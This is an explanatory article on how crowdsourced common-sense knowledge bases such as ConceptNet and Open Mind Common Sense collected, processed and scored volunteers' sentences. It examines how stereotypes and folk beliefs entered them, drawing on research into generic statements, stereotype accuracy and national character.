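# Cultural stereotypes in crowdsourced common-sense knowledge bases

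## How volunteers' sentences became a knowledge base

A common-sense knowledge base is a machine-readable store of everyday statements that its makers assume most people know or believe, such as "lemons are sour", "people want to be warm" and "you often find a hairdryer in a bathroom". The best known, ConceptNet, grew out of a website where members of the public typed such statements in plain English from 2000 on. Developers have used it to help programs interpret text, and some researchers have used it and related collections to work out how cultures differ. Because volunteers typed what they thought, the collection contains opinions, folk beliefs and stereotypes as well as facts. A stereotype here means a generalisation about a social group that people use to form expectations of its members, whether or not it is accurate or unkind.

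Some of the problems with those statements come from what the volunteers believed, and some come from the software that turned their sentences into data. The software is easier to inspect than the volunteers' beliefs.

### Paid engineers and volunteers

AI researchers wanted a store of this kind because writers leave out what every reader knows. *ConceptNet* (Liu and Singh, 2004) gives the example "I got fired today". A program that looks for mood words finds none there, but a human reader knows that losing a job can mean losing money, which people need for food and shelter. *ConceptNet 3* (Havasi, Speer and Alonso) concludes that because people seldom state the obvious, a program cannot reliably learn it from ordinary text, so somebody has to write it down on purpose. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, once guessed that common sense amounts to knowing 30 or 60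 million things.

Doug Lenat began writing down common-sense facts in 1984, with a project named Cyc. Its paid knowledge engineers write assertions by hand in a logical language, CycL, and by 2003 Cyc had over 1.6 million facts about more than 118,000 concepts. CycL is unambiguous, which suits careful deduction, but anyone who wants to apply Cyc to a text must first translate the text from ambiguous English into CycL. Liu and Singh thought the difficulty of this translation, together with the limits on public access to Cyc's content, ruled Cyc out for most work on text.

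Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), at the MIT Media Lab, collected its knowledge from the general public instead. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, reasoned that every ordinary person already has the common sense that machines lack, and that the Web had put millions of them within reach. Laypeople would not learn CycL, so the site accepted English and encouraged sentences that "even a child could understand". Havasi, in *Open Mind Common Sense*, dates the start of the work to 1999. The site opened to the public in September 2000, and by August 2002 it had 456,195 items from 9,296 people, as Singh, Lin, Mueller and colleagues (2002) report in *Open Mind Common Sense: Knowledge Acquisition from the General Public*. The English collection eventually grew to more than a million sentences from over 35,000 contributors.

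At Cyc, a small staff decides what counts as common sense. OMCS left that decision to its volunteers and put off most of the checking. Its designers could tolerate errors because of the applications they had in mind. Lieberman, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2004) argued in *Beating Common Sense* that common sense can be "fail-soft" more easily in interface agents, programs that offer suggestions while a person works, than in systems that must answer a direct question. A poor suggestion takes only a glance from the user. Tolerating errors is reasonable in a tool that helps people find photographs, one of the earliest uses of OMCS, but less so when the statements are about groups of people.

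### From a typed sentence to an assertion

In 2002 the site had about 25 activities, each meant to draw out a different kind of knowledge. Some offered a template with a blank, such as "A hammer is for ___" or "People want ___". The second template turns whatever a volunteer enters into a claim about people in general. Other activities took free text, because Singh worried that templates alone would limit the collection to what the organisers thought mattered. In one, volunteers read a two-line story in which Bob had a cold and went to the doctor, and typed whatever background knowledge occurred to them. The answers Singh prints include "People with colds sneeze" and "The doctor wore a stethoscope around his neck". The story doesn't specify the doctor's sex, so the volunteer who wrote "his" added that detail, perhaps only out of grammatical habit.

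Most programs can do little with English sentences that have not been put into a regular form. ConceptNet stores each statement as an assertion, which consists of two concepts joined by a named relation, such as (dog, HasA, tail). ConceptNet's home page, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, illustrates the conversion with the sentence "You can use an example to explain something" and the record that the software made from it.

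First, a program compares the sentence with an ordered list of patterns, each tied to a relation. This sentence matches "You can use {1} to {2}", whose relation is UsedFor, leaving two strings, "an example" and "explain something". The program then normalises the strings. In the version that Havasi and colleagues describe, it removes punctuation and stop words (very common words that text-processing software often ignores), reduces each remaining word to its stem, and sorts the stems alphabetically, so that different phrasings of one idea become the same concept. For example, "An endangered species of plant" becomes "endang plant speci". In the record on the home page, the finished assertion is (example, UsedFor, explain). The concepts omit "an" and "something", but the record keeps the original wording, along with the contributor's user name and a weight of 1.

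An earlier version also produced statements that nobody had typed. From "A lime is a sour fruit", Liu and Singh's software derived that a lime is a fruit and that a lime is sour. It also "lifted" properties from members to classes. For example, if apples, bananas and peaches are fruits, and all three are sweet, it concluded that fruit is sweet. Liu and Singh do not describe limiting this rule to things like fruit. Applied to several kinds of foreigner, or several professions under one heading, the rule would turn a property of some members into a property of the whole group. They counted separately how often people had uttered a statement and how often the software had inferred it, and their toolkit gave less weight to inferred statements.

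### What happens to "some" and "most"

Words like "some" and "most" can greatly change the meaning of a statement about a group. "Some lawyers are dishonest" would be hard to deny of any large profession. "Lawyers are dishonest" is a generic statement, a generalisation without a quantifier, which leaves open how many lawyers it covers. Whether the software kept a volunteer's "some" or "most" depended on the word's position in the sentence and the version of the software.

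A word like "some" could be lost inside a noun phrase. Liu and Singh's version stripped determiners such as "the" and "a", and grammarians often class "some" as a determiner too. The version also stripped modal verbs, so "should do the laundry" would become "do laundry", and a demand would look like a description. Havasi and colleagues do not print their list of stop words. They took their stemmer from Snowball, a library of stemming programs whose own English stop list includes "all", "most", "some" and "few", but they may have used a different list.

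The database itself gives firmer evidence. Diochnos (2013), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis*, examined the tables of a February 2010 copy of ConceptNet 4 and found an assertion that links "most people" to "read book". The assertion used a separate concept named "most people", but the table that assigns phrases to concepts put "most people" under "person". The two treatments were probably left over from different rounds of processing. "Person" has the most links of any concept in the collection, with 19,172 against 2,893 for the next, "something", so once "most people" is merged into it, the "most" is hard to recover.

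ConceptNet 4 preserved adverbs of frequency better, because it had a field for them. Its makers gave each adverb a value between −10 and 10. The counts below are derived from Diochnos's cumulative totals for English assertions with a positive score.

| Word in the sentence | Value | Assertions |
|---|---:|---:|
| always | 10 | 386 |
| almost always | 9 | 59 |
| usually | 8 | 1,772 |
| often | 7 | 2,713 |
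| none | 5 | 466,613 |
| sometimes | 4 | 7,329 |
| occasionally | 2 | 7 |
| rarely | −2 | 115 |
| not | −5 | 13,208 |
| never | −10 | 187 |

Nearly 95% of the assertions have only the default value, and about one in forty has an adverb of frequency. The default of 5 is also an odd choice because it is higher than the value for "sometimes". On this scale, "lawyers are dishonest" is therefore a stronger claim than "lawyers are sometimes dishonest", although the person who typed the first may have had no particular rate in mind. The scale can show how often a relation holds, but not the share of a group it holds for, which is what "some" and "most" express.

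Elsewhere a quantifier has survived by accident as part of a label. ConceptNet still shows "Some people in Australia" as the first term of an assertion about what they are capable of, and its page for *human beings* lists "All of the undergraduates at MIT" as a type of human being. In another entry, the relation HasProperty joins "Some people think mathamatics" to "difficult". The pattern cut that sentence in the wrong place, so a remark about what some people think became a concept with the property "difficult". A program that only follows links between concepts cannot use the quantifiers in these labels, even though a human reader can see them.

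### Scores, votes and denials

Each assertion also has a score. In ConceptNet 3, the score is the number of people who independently entered a sentence that reduces to that assertion, plus the number of users who voted for it, minus the number who voted against it. Most of the points came from people entering the same assertion. The top English entry, "Dogs are a kind of animal", came from 101 different users.

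The scores mattered most when the software drew analogies. It treated two concepts as similar if they occupied the same position in many assertions. If one had an assertion that the other lacked, the software proposed the missing one and asked a user about it. It ignored assertions with a score of zero or less and weighted the rest by the logarithm of the score, so going from 10 supporters to 100 counted for about as much as going from 1 to 10. This kept very popular beliefs from dominating the results, but a belief that one person had typed once was still included.

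One objector could remove a statement that only one person had typed, because its score fell to zero, but removing a statement that twenty people had typed took twenty objectors. Any protection that voting gave against stereotypes was therefore weakest against the widely shared ones.

Havasi and colleagues recorded denial in a field separate from the score, called polarity, which is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one, so they did not intend a low score to mean that a statement is false. "People don't want to be hurt" has negative polarity and a high score, because several people affirmed it. Entries with scores at or below zero are mostly useless statements that can hardly be called false, such as "Joe is a cat" and "A garage is for asdfghjkl". The lowest-scoring English entry that Diochnos found, at −10, is "college is a kind of musical instrument". About 13% of the English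 assertions in ConceptNet 4 had scores of zero or below. The separation between denial and low scores must have been less clear in practice, because users voted without giving a reason, and an objection to an insult took away one point, just as an objection to a typing error did.

Few assertions in ConceptNet are denials. In ConceptNet 3, only 1.8% of the English assertions and 4.4% of the Portuguese ones had negative polarity. In ConceptNet 4 the English share was 2.7%, and more than a quarter of those concerned what someone or something does not want. Few volunteers seem to have entered statements about what a group of people is not like. Even when volunteers had entered both a statement and its denial, the software did not weigh them against each other. Diochnos found "man is a kind of animal" with a score of 3 and "man is not animal" with a score of 1, and both counted as valid.

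### The quality check of 2002

Singh, Lin and colleagues had seven judges review a sample of 3,245 sentences. The judges threw out 12.3% as garbage and rated the rest from 1 to 5 on several scales, including neutrality. Of those rated, 82% got a 4 or a 5 for neutrality. "Men should do the laundry" was among those that got a 1. Havasi and colleagues cite the check as a good result and add that the judges found three quarters of the assertions largely true, and 84% common enough for someone to know by high school.

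The neutrality figure excludes the items discarded as garbage. Neutral items made up 72% of everything sampled. The other rated items, about 510, scored 3 or less, which covers anything from mild opinion to plain prejudice. At the same rate, the whole collection of August 2002 would have contained about 72,000 such items.

If the 3,245 sentences were drawn at random, they are enough to estimate the garbage rate to within about one percentage point. Seven judges are very few, however, and more sentences would not have made up for that. Their ratings can establish that much of the collection is usable and that openly slanted statements are present but not dominant. But judges can only mark down a slant that they notice. "Men should do the laundry" is easy to notice because it makes a demand and reverses a familiar arrangement. The same judges might well have considered a sentence that merely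 described women doing the laundry neutral, especially if they shared a background with the people who typed it.

The check also could not show how the collection treats any particular group. If one sentence in 500 mentioned a given nationality, the sample would have contained six or seven of them, too few to estimate a reliable rate. The neutrality scale also did not distinguish between kinds of slant, so a low mark for an opinion about food counted the same as one for an opinion about foreigners.

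In a different test of accuracy and coverage, Havasi and colleagues later compared ConceptNet 3 with WordNet, a dictionary-like database that experts at Princeton compiled. Where both resources had the two words, WordNet confirmed 45% of ConceptNet's "is a" statements, against 4% for randomly shuffled ones. In a sample of ten statements that WordNet did not confirm, one appears in their table only as "(offensive statement)". The reason given for the mismatch is "unreliable", the only category available for an insult. The sample is too small to estimate how common such statements were.

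### ConceptNet 5 and its present condition

Up to version 4, ConceptNet was largely the OMCS sentences in another form. Version 5 put them together with much else. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, list the other sources:

- Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary
- WordNet and its counterparts in other languages
- a Japanese dictionary, JMDict
- part of Cyc, in a free edition named OpenCyc
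- facts from the summary boxes of Wikipedia articles
- "games with a purpose", in which players reveal their word associations as they play

The new version had over 21 million assertions, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary. ConceptNet 4's assertions, in all languages, would make up about 4% of that total. Speer and colleagues still credit OMCS and the games with much of ConceptNet's character. Dictionaries mainly supply synonyms and translations, while the volunteers and players supplied statements about what things are for and what they are part of. The new version also stopped reducing English words to a base form, so "drive" and "driving" became separate but linked entries.

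ConceptNet's page for a term mixes statements from different sources. The heading of the *young people* page lists its sources as OMCS contributors, a Chinese dictionary, a Japanese dictionary, and players of a word game named Verbosity. Below it are Chinese and Japanese synonyms and, a few lines later, two properties of young people, "mature" and "rash at times". An assertion's weight does little to show which kind of statement it is. In *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*, Liu (2015) asked the project's mailing list what the weight meant. Another user suggested that it reflected how often a connection appeared in the source material, and Speer agreed.

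Havasi says the project no longer actively crowdsources, and the Japanese effort, which ran longer than most, ended in 2016. ConceptNet's home page now advises anyone who finds a term missing to add it to Wiktionary. Version 5.8, still listed as the current version on ConceptNet's pages, came out in May 2020 with newer French and German dictionary data and a filter for some offensive entries. In April 2021, Speer (2021) announced in the *ConceptNet blog* the end of a job at Luminoso, the company that had developed ConceptNet, promised that the project would continue, and directed readers to a new site for updates.

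There is little evidence of how much people use ConceptNet now. An April 2019 post on the same blog reported over 250,000 queries a day, and no later post there updates the figure. In July 2026, API Evangelist (2026), a consultancy that rates the interfaces through which programs request data, still had a profile of ConceptNet's interface, with a score of 42.9 out of 100. The score is based on what the consultancy could find published about the interface and does not measure how many programs use it. The volunteers no longer add sentences or vote on them, so a doubtful sentence from the early 2000s keeps whatever support it had when they left, unless a maintainer removes it by hand.

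## What a common-sense statement records: fact, shared belief or stereotype

Old sentences stay in ConceptNet partly because it is hard to say what would count as an error in them. ConceptNet's *horseshoe* page lists a horseshoe as "a metal protector", "a symbol for luck" and a "lucky charm". A horseshoe protects a hoof whatever people think, but it is a symbol for luck only because enough people treat it as one. "Lucky charm" could mean an object that people keep in the hope of luck or one that brings luck.

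ConceptNet has a separate page for the plural, *horseshoes*, which keeps the contributors' hedged wording that horseshoes can be "thought to bring luck". Its *lucky charm* page lists "give a person good luck", without a hedge, among the things a lucky charm is capable of. A program that follows the link from horseshoe to lucky charm, and then to what lucky charms can do, will infer that horseshoes give people luck.

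A stored sentence may express any of four things, and different evidence bears on each.

| What the sentence expresses | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | Dew is wet | Observations of dew |
| A belief that many people hold | Many people think horseshoes bring luck | A survey in which few people think so |
| A norm | Men should do the laundry | A community that does not expect this of men |
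| A generalisation about a group | Lawyers are dishonest | Unclear until someone says how many lawyers it covers |

A generalisation about a group, such as "Lawyers are dishonest", may be somebody's attempt to state a fact about the group or a report of what people commonly say about it. ConceptNet uses the same format for both.

Some entries lack so much context that a reader can only guess what the contributor meant. ConceptNet's *bad luck* page lists "going for a haircut" as a cause of bad luck. The contributor may have been passing on a custom, since many Hindus avoid haircuts on Tuesdays and many Chinese families avoid them in the first days of the New Year. Without the day and the community, the entry is a false claim about haircuts. ConceptNet's *bad thing* page again puts the attribution inside a label, listing "some people think that competition" as a type of bad thing.

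The entries also contradict one another if they are read as facts. ConceptNet's *superstition* page lists luck as a type of superstition and superstition as a type of bad thing, which would make luck a bad thing, yet lucky charms are supposed to bring luck. The contradiction is unsurprising if the entries record beliefs, since some people trust in charms and others scoff at them.

The same thing happens outside ConceptNet. Quasimodo, a knowledge base extracted largely from search suggestions and online questions, has the sentence "black cats are supposed to be unlucky", from Google's autocomplete, with a plausibility of 0.87. Dice, a system that rescores such statements, has a version from Quasimodo without "supposed to", listed on its *black cat* page as "is unluky" [sic]. Dice also lists black cats under "be considered lucky", with a plausibility of 0.96. Black cats cannot be both lucky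 and unlucky, although people in different places can consider them one or the other.

Dictionaries caused a related problem, which ConceptNet's maintainers explained when they released version 5.8. A dictionary can define a slur, label it offensive and describe its history. In ConceptNet, the definition became a link between the slur and the ordinary word for the group, and links there "appear with no context". Without the label and history, a record of how some people talk about a group became an association with the group itself.

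### What a high score is evidence for

*Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) quotes the Open Mind Common Sense home page, which asked for "all those aspects of the world that we all understand so well" that people take them for granted. People can also take falsehoods for granted, so a volunteer who typed that horseshoes bring luck was following the instructions, whether or not they believed it.

A statement's score or weight reflects how many people entered or endorsed it, so it measures agreement among contributors. Agreement is good evidence of truth when people have looked for themselves and their mistakes are unrelated. This applies to the statement that dew is wet, because thousands of people have touched dew. Hardly anyone has tested whether horseshoes bring luck, and those who agree that they do mostly learned the belief from each other. The twentieth person to enter it therefore adds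 almost no evidence that it is true, but does add evidence that it is widely known.

"Dogs can sense fear" is a popular belief that might be correct, which places it between the dew and horseshoe examples. ConceptNet gives it a weight of 5.29 and lists six contributor names, but one of the three names it displays appears twice, so there may be only five contributors. "You are likely to find a notebook on a desk" has the same weight, with eight names. More endorsements could not settle whether dogs sense fear, but experiments on how they respond to frightened people could.

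The weights are a loose measure even of agreement. ConceptNet gives "books are on a shelf" a weight of 10.2 from 27 listed contributors, but "apples are red" 9.59 from 28. In the discussion that Liu started, Speer explained in 2016 that an assertion's weight is the sum of its sources' contributions, which the developers had set ad hoc. Two years later, Diochnos read the code and found that a volunteer's sentence started at 1.0, while an entry from WordNet, which experts compiled, started at 1.0 or 2.0.

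The number of people who contributed a statement also can't be converted into the percentage of a population that believes it, because the number depends on how many people happened to think of the sentence or answered a prompt that led to it. The statement about books on the shelf came from 27 contributors, fewer than one in a thousand of the 35,000 who added to the English collection, yet nearly all of the others would surely have agreed with it.

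In its FAQ, ConceptNet (2017) described the weights as "Made-up numbers" and a rough guide to which statements to trust more. That is reasonable advice for telling sensible statements from typing errors. ConceptNet also accepted that some falsehoods will always remain, but said that machine learning can cope with errors "as long as the errors are not systematic". Unlike most typing errors, a folk belief or prejudice that many contributors share is systematic, and it gets a higher weight than an unpopular truth.

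### Generic statements

Most stored sentences about groups are generic statements. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian classify a statement as generic if it doesn't answer the question "How many?" For example, "books are paperbacks" is generic because it doesn't indicate a proportion, as "the majority of books are paperbacks" does. Generic statements also allow exceptions, so people can say that ducks lay eggs without meaning that male ducks do.

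Whether people accept a generic statement depends surprisingly little on how common the trait is. Fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, as Bian and Cimpian point out, yet people judge "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" to be true. Few people accept that "books are paperbacks", even though most books are.

In *Generics: Cognition and Acquisition* (2008), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explained the mosquito case by the danger involved. She argued that people will extend a striking or harmful trait from a few cases to a whole kind if they suppose that the other members are disposed to have it too. Generalising quickly about things that can kill is useful. Leslie later applied the idea to prejudice, where this supposition is harmful. People treat a few violent individuals as evidence about everyone who shares their religion, but not about everyone who shares their shoe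 size, because they suppose a common disposition only in the first group.

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman tested part of this in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (2010), using invented animals so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Some participants learned what share of animals called lorches had purple feathers, then judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. Many accepted the sentence when the share was 30%, and even when it was 10%. People accepted such sentences more readily when the trait was dangerous or distinctive. Other participants read only the generic sentence and estimated what share of lorches had the trait. Bian and Cimpian report that most of these estimates were above 90%.

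Contributors to a knowledge base and the people who use it are in similar positions to those two groups of participants. A volunteer may type "lawyers are dishonest" after meeting two dishonest lawyers, and a reader or developer who later finds the sentence may take it to cover nearly all lawyers. Both mistakes are common, and the claim becomes broader because the reader or developer receives only the sentence, without the experience that led the volunteer to write it.

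Bian and Cimpian also describe evidence that generic beliefs are hard to change. In an experiment by Chambers, Graham and Turner, four-year-olds heard that "pagons", another invented kind, were friendly. Those who then met an unfriendly pagon expected new pagons to be friendly as often as those who had not met one. Children and adults also tend to take a generic to describe what members of a group are like by nature, even when the trait has an outside cause such as poverty or schooling.

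*The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019), by contrast, ties generics to prevalence. It treats a generic as a claim that the trait's prevalence is above a threshold the speaker leaves unstated. If the listener considers every threshold from 0 to 100% equally likely, the chance that a prevalence *p* exceeds it is *p*. The listener therefore multiplies the prior probability of each possible prevalence by that prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to one. This rules out a prevalence of zero. Since most kinds of animal never carry West Nile virus, "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is informative even if only 1% of them do, because the listener learns that the prevalence isn't zero. On this view, prevalence matters a great deal, but so do prior expectations. "Lawyers are dishonest" might then mean only that lawyers are more dishonest than people in other professions,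 and a knowledge base doesn't record what comparison the contributor had in mind.

### Stereotypes, cultural knowledge and who is speaking

Some psychologists include error in the definition of "stereotype". Miller and Turnbull, in a 1986 review, defined stereotypes as beliefs that are "widely shared and generally invalid". In everyday usage, the word often also implies hostility. The social psychologist Lee Jussim uses a neutral definition, in which stereotypes are beliefs about the attributes of social groups, whether or not those beliefs are accurate or hostile.

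In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim makes two objections to defining stereotypes as false. First, if every belief about groups were inaccurate, it would be inaccurate both to believe that two groups differ and to believe that they do not. Second, if only false beliefs counted as stereotypes, researchers would have to prove a belief false before calling it one, which they have rarely done. The second objection is a practical problem for people who work on knowledge bases, because they cannot check a statement such as "lawyers are dishonest" against census data.

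The neutral definition covers many harmless sentences, so finding a stereotype in ConceptNet is not in itself a criticism. A critic also has to argue that the sentence is false or insulting, or that a program applies it to people it does not fit.

Cultural knowledge is information about practices, norms or beliefs common in a community, with some indication of where and among whom they hold. A sentence can be both cultural knowledge and a stereotype, since people also form expectations from accurate information. Useful cultural knowledge differs from a bare generalisation mostly by including where and among whom it holds, and ConceptNet's basic format of two concepts and a relation has no place for this. *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) describes a format in which an assertion can have short qualifying phrases of eight kinds, including place, and separate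 scores for saliency (how readily the statement comes to mind) and typicality (how generally it holds). The statement that mosquitoes carry West Nile virus would ideally score high on saliency and low on typicality.

It also matters whether the writer of a sentence belongs to the group it describes. Members know what outsiders miss, such as what a custom means and what happens to someone who ignores it. Outsiders notice what members find too ordinary to mention, but they tend to focus on differences from home and may know the group only from films or the news. A user name does not show whether the writer is a member.

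People can also describe their own group inaccurately. They may flatter their nation or repeat what foreigners say about it. They are often outsiders to other groups in the same country, as a city dweller is to the villagers whose weddings they describe.

### The dispute over accuracy

Jussim cites more than 50 studies to argue that stereotypes are far more accurate than textbooks suggest. In a typical study, students might estimate the college graduation rates of five ethnic groups, and the researchers would compare the estimates with census figures. The correlation with the real figures exceeds 0.5 nearly always when the researchers average the class's estimates first, and about half the time for individual students. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large.

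Those are strong results, but a correlation only measures whether people have the groups in roughly the right order and spacing. It can be perfect even when every estimate is 40 points too high, so researchers also look at the size of the errors. Averaging the estimates also improves the results, because one student's overestimate cancels another's underestimate.

Bian and Cimpian do not dispute the estimates, but they argue that most stereotypes are generic beliefs, and that percentage estimates are the wrong way to test those. More people would agree that Asians are good at maths than that Asians are right-handed, although the same people know that right-handedness is more common. They add that generic beliefs may matter more in practice. In a study by Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg, people's acceptance of a generic statement predicted what they expected of an unfamiliar member of a category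 better than their own percentage estimates did, with an effect 53% larger. The estimates still had some influence, and Bian and Cimpian call their conclusion bold and ask for more research.

Jussim replies that nobody has counted how many stereotypes are generic. He also says the argument he is answering commits the "processistic fallacy", which means identifying a mental process that could produce errors and assuming, without checking, that it has. He particularly criticizes one of its examples, the claim that more people believe "Muslims are terrorists" than "Muslims are female". According to Jussim, the evidence for this claim was politicians' remarks and a rise in hate crimes, with no measurement of what people believe. People can also agree with a generic statement without believing that it holds in every case. Jussim, for example, would say that Alaska is cold, even though he knows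 that Juneau often reaches 70°F.

Jussim has the stronger argument about what people believe in general, because the share of stereotypes that are generic is an empirical question and Bian and Cimpian offer no figure. But Jussim's counterargument that people's estimates would bear no relation to the real statistics if stereotypes were generic misses their point. Bian and Cimpian had already granted that people often know the statistics, and argued that people hold the generic belief anyway.

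The great majority of sentences in a common-sense knowledge base are generic, because contributors filled in templates for generic sentences and the software kept sentences of that form. The accuracy studies therefore offer ConceptNet little support. They averaged numerical estimates, so individual errors could cancel, whereas ConceptNet counts endorsements of a sentence with no number in it. If a hundred people each think that 10% of lawyers are dishonest, and each therefore accepts "lawyers are dishonest", ConceptNet stores that sentence with a very high score and without the 10%. Jussim's point about Alaska also makes such a sentence harder to defend, since we can only find out what the contributors meant by asking them.

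### National character

Jussim allows two exceptions to the general finding that stereotypes are accurate. Political stereotypes exaggerate real differences between parties, and stereotypes of national character often don't match personality test results. The second exception covers many of the statements a program would look up in a knowledge base about cultures.

The main study, *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano et al., 2005), asked 3,989 people in 49 cultures to describe the typical member of their own culture on a set of personality traits. It compared these descriptions with the average scores of real members on a standard personality questionnaire, which some people had filled in about themselves and others about someone they knew. People from the same culture largely agreed with one another, but their descriptions did not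 match the measured averages. For example, Americans described the typical American as assertive and Canadians described the typical Canadian as submissive, but the two countries' measured assertiveness was nearly the same.

This is close to a direct test of whether agreement implies accuracy, and for national character it did not. The judges were insiders, but outsiders seem to do no better. *Accuracy of National Stereotypes in Central Europe* (Hřebíčková and Graf, 2014) compared insiders with judges from neighbouring countries, across five countries, and found that the neighbours were no more accurate.

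The weak point is the questionnaire, because people who rate their own punctuality probably compare themselves with those around them. A punctual person in a very punctual country may therefore give a middling answer, and if everyone does this, real differences between countries disappear from the averages. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) examined this problem for conscientiousness, using outward signs such as the accuracy of public clocks and the speed of postal workers. These signs matched nations' reputations for conscientiousness well but did not match the questionnaire averages.

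McCrae and colleagues (2013) defended the questionnaires in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*. Using new descriptions from 26 cultures, they again found that people agreed about national character but that their shared view was only weakly related to measured personality. The two sides still disagree about which measure is right. Measures based on clocks and post offices are also flawed, since a rich country can afford better ones whatever its citizens are like. The 2005 result shows that people can agree closely about a nation's character when the best-established personality tests do not support their view. Because the right measure is still disputed, the result does not prove that every national reputation is false.

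### Four hard cases

"Wear black at a funeral" is a familiar norm in much of Europe and the Americas, but white is the customary colour of mourning for many Hindus and in parts of East Asia. The statement is false if it is meant to cover all funerals, but it may be excellent cultural knowledge about a named community, particularly if it comes from someone who would know whether wearing grey would offend. An early version of ConceptNet's software would also have dropped any "should" that marked the statement as a norm.

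"Going to a restaurant is for the rich" is harder to classify. It could be a fact about prices, which anyone can check against local wages for a given year. It could also be a norm about who belongs in restaurants, or a complaint about the rich. A contributor who cannot afford to eat out knows first-hand what it is like to be priced out, but may not know how the rich spend their evenings. If software then files the sentence under the contributor's country, the sentence becomes a claim about how a whole nation views restaurants, which the contributor may not have intended.

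A national dinner hour, such as "Spaniards have dinner at ten", seems the easiest of these to defend because it can be checked against surveys of how people spend their day. But the sentence gives a single time, while a survey would show a range that varies between weekdays and weekends and for families with small children. On the neutral definition, the sentence is a stereotype as well as a piece of cultural knowledge. A wrong guess based on it would usually mean nothing worse than inviting someone at the wrong time, so it is less worrying than a sentence about honesty or violence.

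Any definition that requires hostility excludes a compliment such as "the Japanese are polite", and a judge looking for slanted sentences might well accept it. Politeness, unlike a dinner hour, has no agreed measure, and given the national-character studies, even a large number of endorsements should count for little. Contributors are more likely to have observed a practice, such as bowing or using formal speech with strangers. "In Japan people often bow when they greet each other" records the practice and the place without presenting a custom as a trait.

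Praising a group can also do harm. Cimpian, Mu and Erickson (2012), in *Who Is Good at This Game?*, gave 192 children aged four to seven an unfamiliar task. Those who heard that a group was good at it (for example, "boys are good at this game") did worse than other children, even when they belonged to that group.

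## Whose common sense was collected

Nobody knows who typed most of the sentences in Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), so it is usually unclear whether a sentence about a group came from a member of that group or an outsider. In 2007 Havasi and colleagues counted 14,000 registered contributors to the English site but gave no breakdown by country, age or sex. Chung (2006), who reused the OMCS sentences in the MIT master's thesis *GlobalMind*, describes them as English sentences "without any cultural information".

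We can infer a little about the contributors from how the site worked. They chose to take part, had Internet access in the early 2000s, could write English, and were willing to type obvious remarks for no pay. Most were probably American, since an American university ran the site in English, but nobody seems to have measured this. Nor does anyone seem to have tested the assumption that they were mostly young, male and well educated, though demographic figures published by a sister project in Brazil make it more plausible.

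### The Brazilian volunteers

The Federal University of São Carlos opened a Portuguese version of OMCS in August 2005. By 2007 it had over 160,000 statements, all entered through templates. Contributors had to register, and *Machines with good sense* (Anacleto, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2008) described the 1,499 who had registered.

| Registered contributors | Share |
|---|---:|
| Men | 80.7% |
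| Under 30 | 88.6% |
| College or postgraduate education | 79.6% |
| From the South-east | 72.8% |
| From the South | 15.3% |
| From the rest of Brazil | 12.0% |

More than 40% of Brazilians live in the regions that supplied that last 12%. Anacleto and colleagues attribute the imbalance to easier Internet access in the richer South-east and South.

The figures are for accounts, and the sentences may be even more lopsided. The collection grew mainly after newspaper articles and prize contests. The first contest, held for Carnival in 2006, gave project T-shirts and MIT pens to the three people who entered the most sentences. A few enthusiasts could have written a large part of the collection, but Anacleto and colleagues do not report how many sentences each person wrote.

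The site's prompts also affected what people wrote about. The software built new templates out of earlier answers, so if one person answered that you usually find a screw in a chair, another might be asked what a screw is for. The knowledge base held only two facts about AIDS until the researchers added templates on sexual education, which brought in 3,357 contributions in about 21 months. A subject may be missing from such a collection only because no template led to it.

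Templates probably raised the scores too. The top Portuguese assertion, "People sleep when they are tired", came from 318 users, about three times as many as the top English one, although the English site had roughly nine times as many registered contributors. Havasi and colleagues suggest that answers coincided more often because users entered every Portuguese sentence through a template. A higher score in Portuguese is therefore poor evidence that Brazilians agree with each other more than English speakers do.

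The Brazilian team required registration because they thought common sense differs from group to group. In *Improving Human-Computer Interaction by Developing Culture-sensitive Applications based on Common Sense Knowledge*, Anacleto and de Carvalho argue that if most people with the same background said "Avocado is red", it would be common sense in that community and the knowledge base should include it. Reviewers could reject gibberish and misspellings but not falsehoods. This policy only makes sense if users can tell which community a sentence came from, and the Brazilian software could build separate networks by contributors' gender, age and level of education. The English OMCS was just as permissive but had no contributor profiles.

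### GlobalMind: English sentences from Koreans and Germans

Chung's own website, GlobalMind, opened in December 2005 in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. It recorded the language of each sentence and, separately, the contributor's cultural background. By 14 June 2006 it had 32,254 sentences, not counting those from OMCS.

| Language | Sentences | Cultural background | Sentences |
|---|---:|---|---:|
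| Korean | 15,140 | Korea | 19,031 |
| Japanese | 9,010 | Japan | 9,129 |
| English | 7,787 | Germany | 1,657 |
| Chinese | 317 | United States | 1,360 |
| | | All others and unknown | 1,077 |

Americans wrote at most 17% of the English sentences, even if they all wrote only in English. People with a German background contributed more than Americans did, and presumably wrote mostly in English because the site had no German version. People with a Korean background wrote at least 3,891 sentences in languages other than Korean, probably mostly English. Inferring culture from language would therefore have attributed thousands of sentences to the wrong country.

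The site also asked bilingual users to translate existing sentences. If the table counts those translations, some of the English entries are Korean common sense translated into English, which is another reason not to treat them as American.

GlobalMind's mix of contributors can't be used to estimate the mix at OMCS, because it reflects whom Chung managed to recruit, partly with gift certificates from Amazon, Amazon Japan and the Korean shop Interpark. A far larger share of OMCS contributors may well have been American. Chung seems to have assumed so, because the thesis reuses the OMCS sentences and refers to GlobalMind's English network as "English/America". With that label, programs that work out how Americans differ from Koreans would treat a sentence typed into OMCS by a Canadian or an Indian as American.

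GlobalMind also treated each combination of a language and a country as one cultural unit. This was better than no label, but it assumed that people within a country share their customs.

### How an unlabelled majority becomes the default

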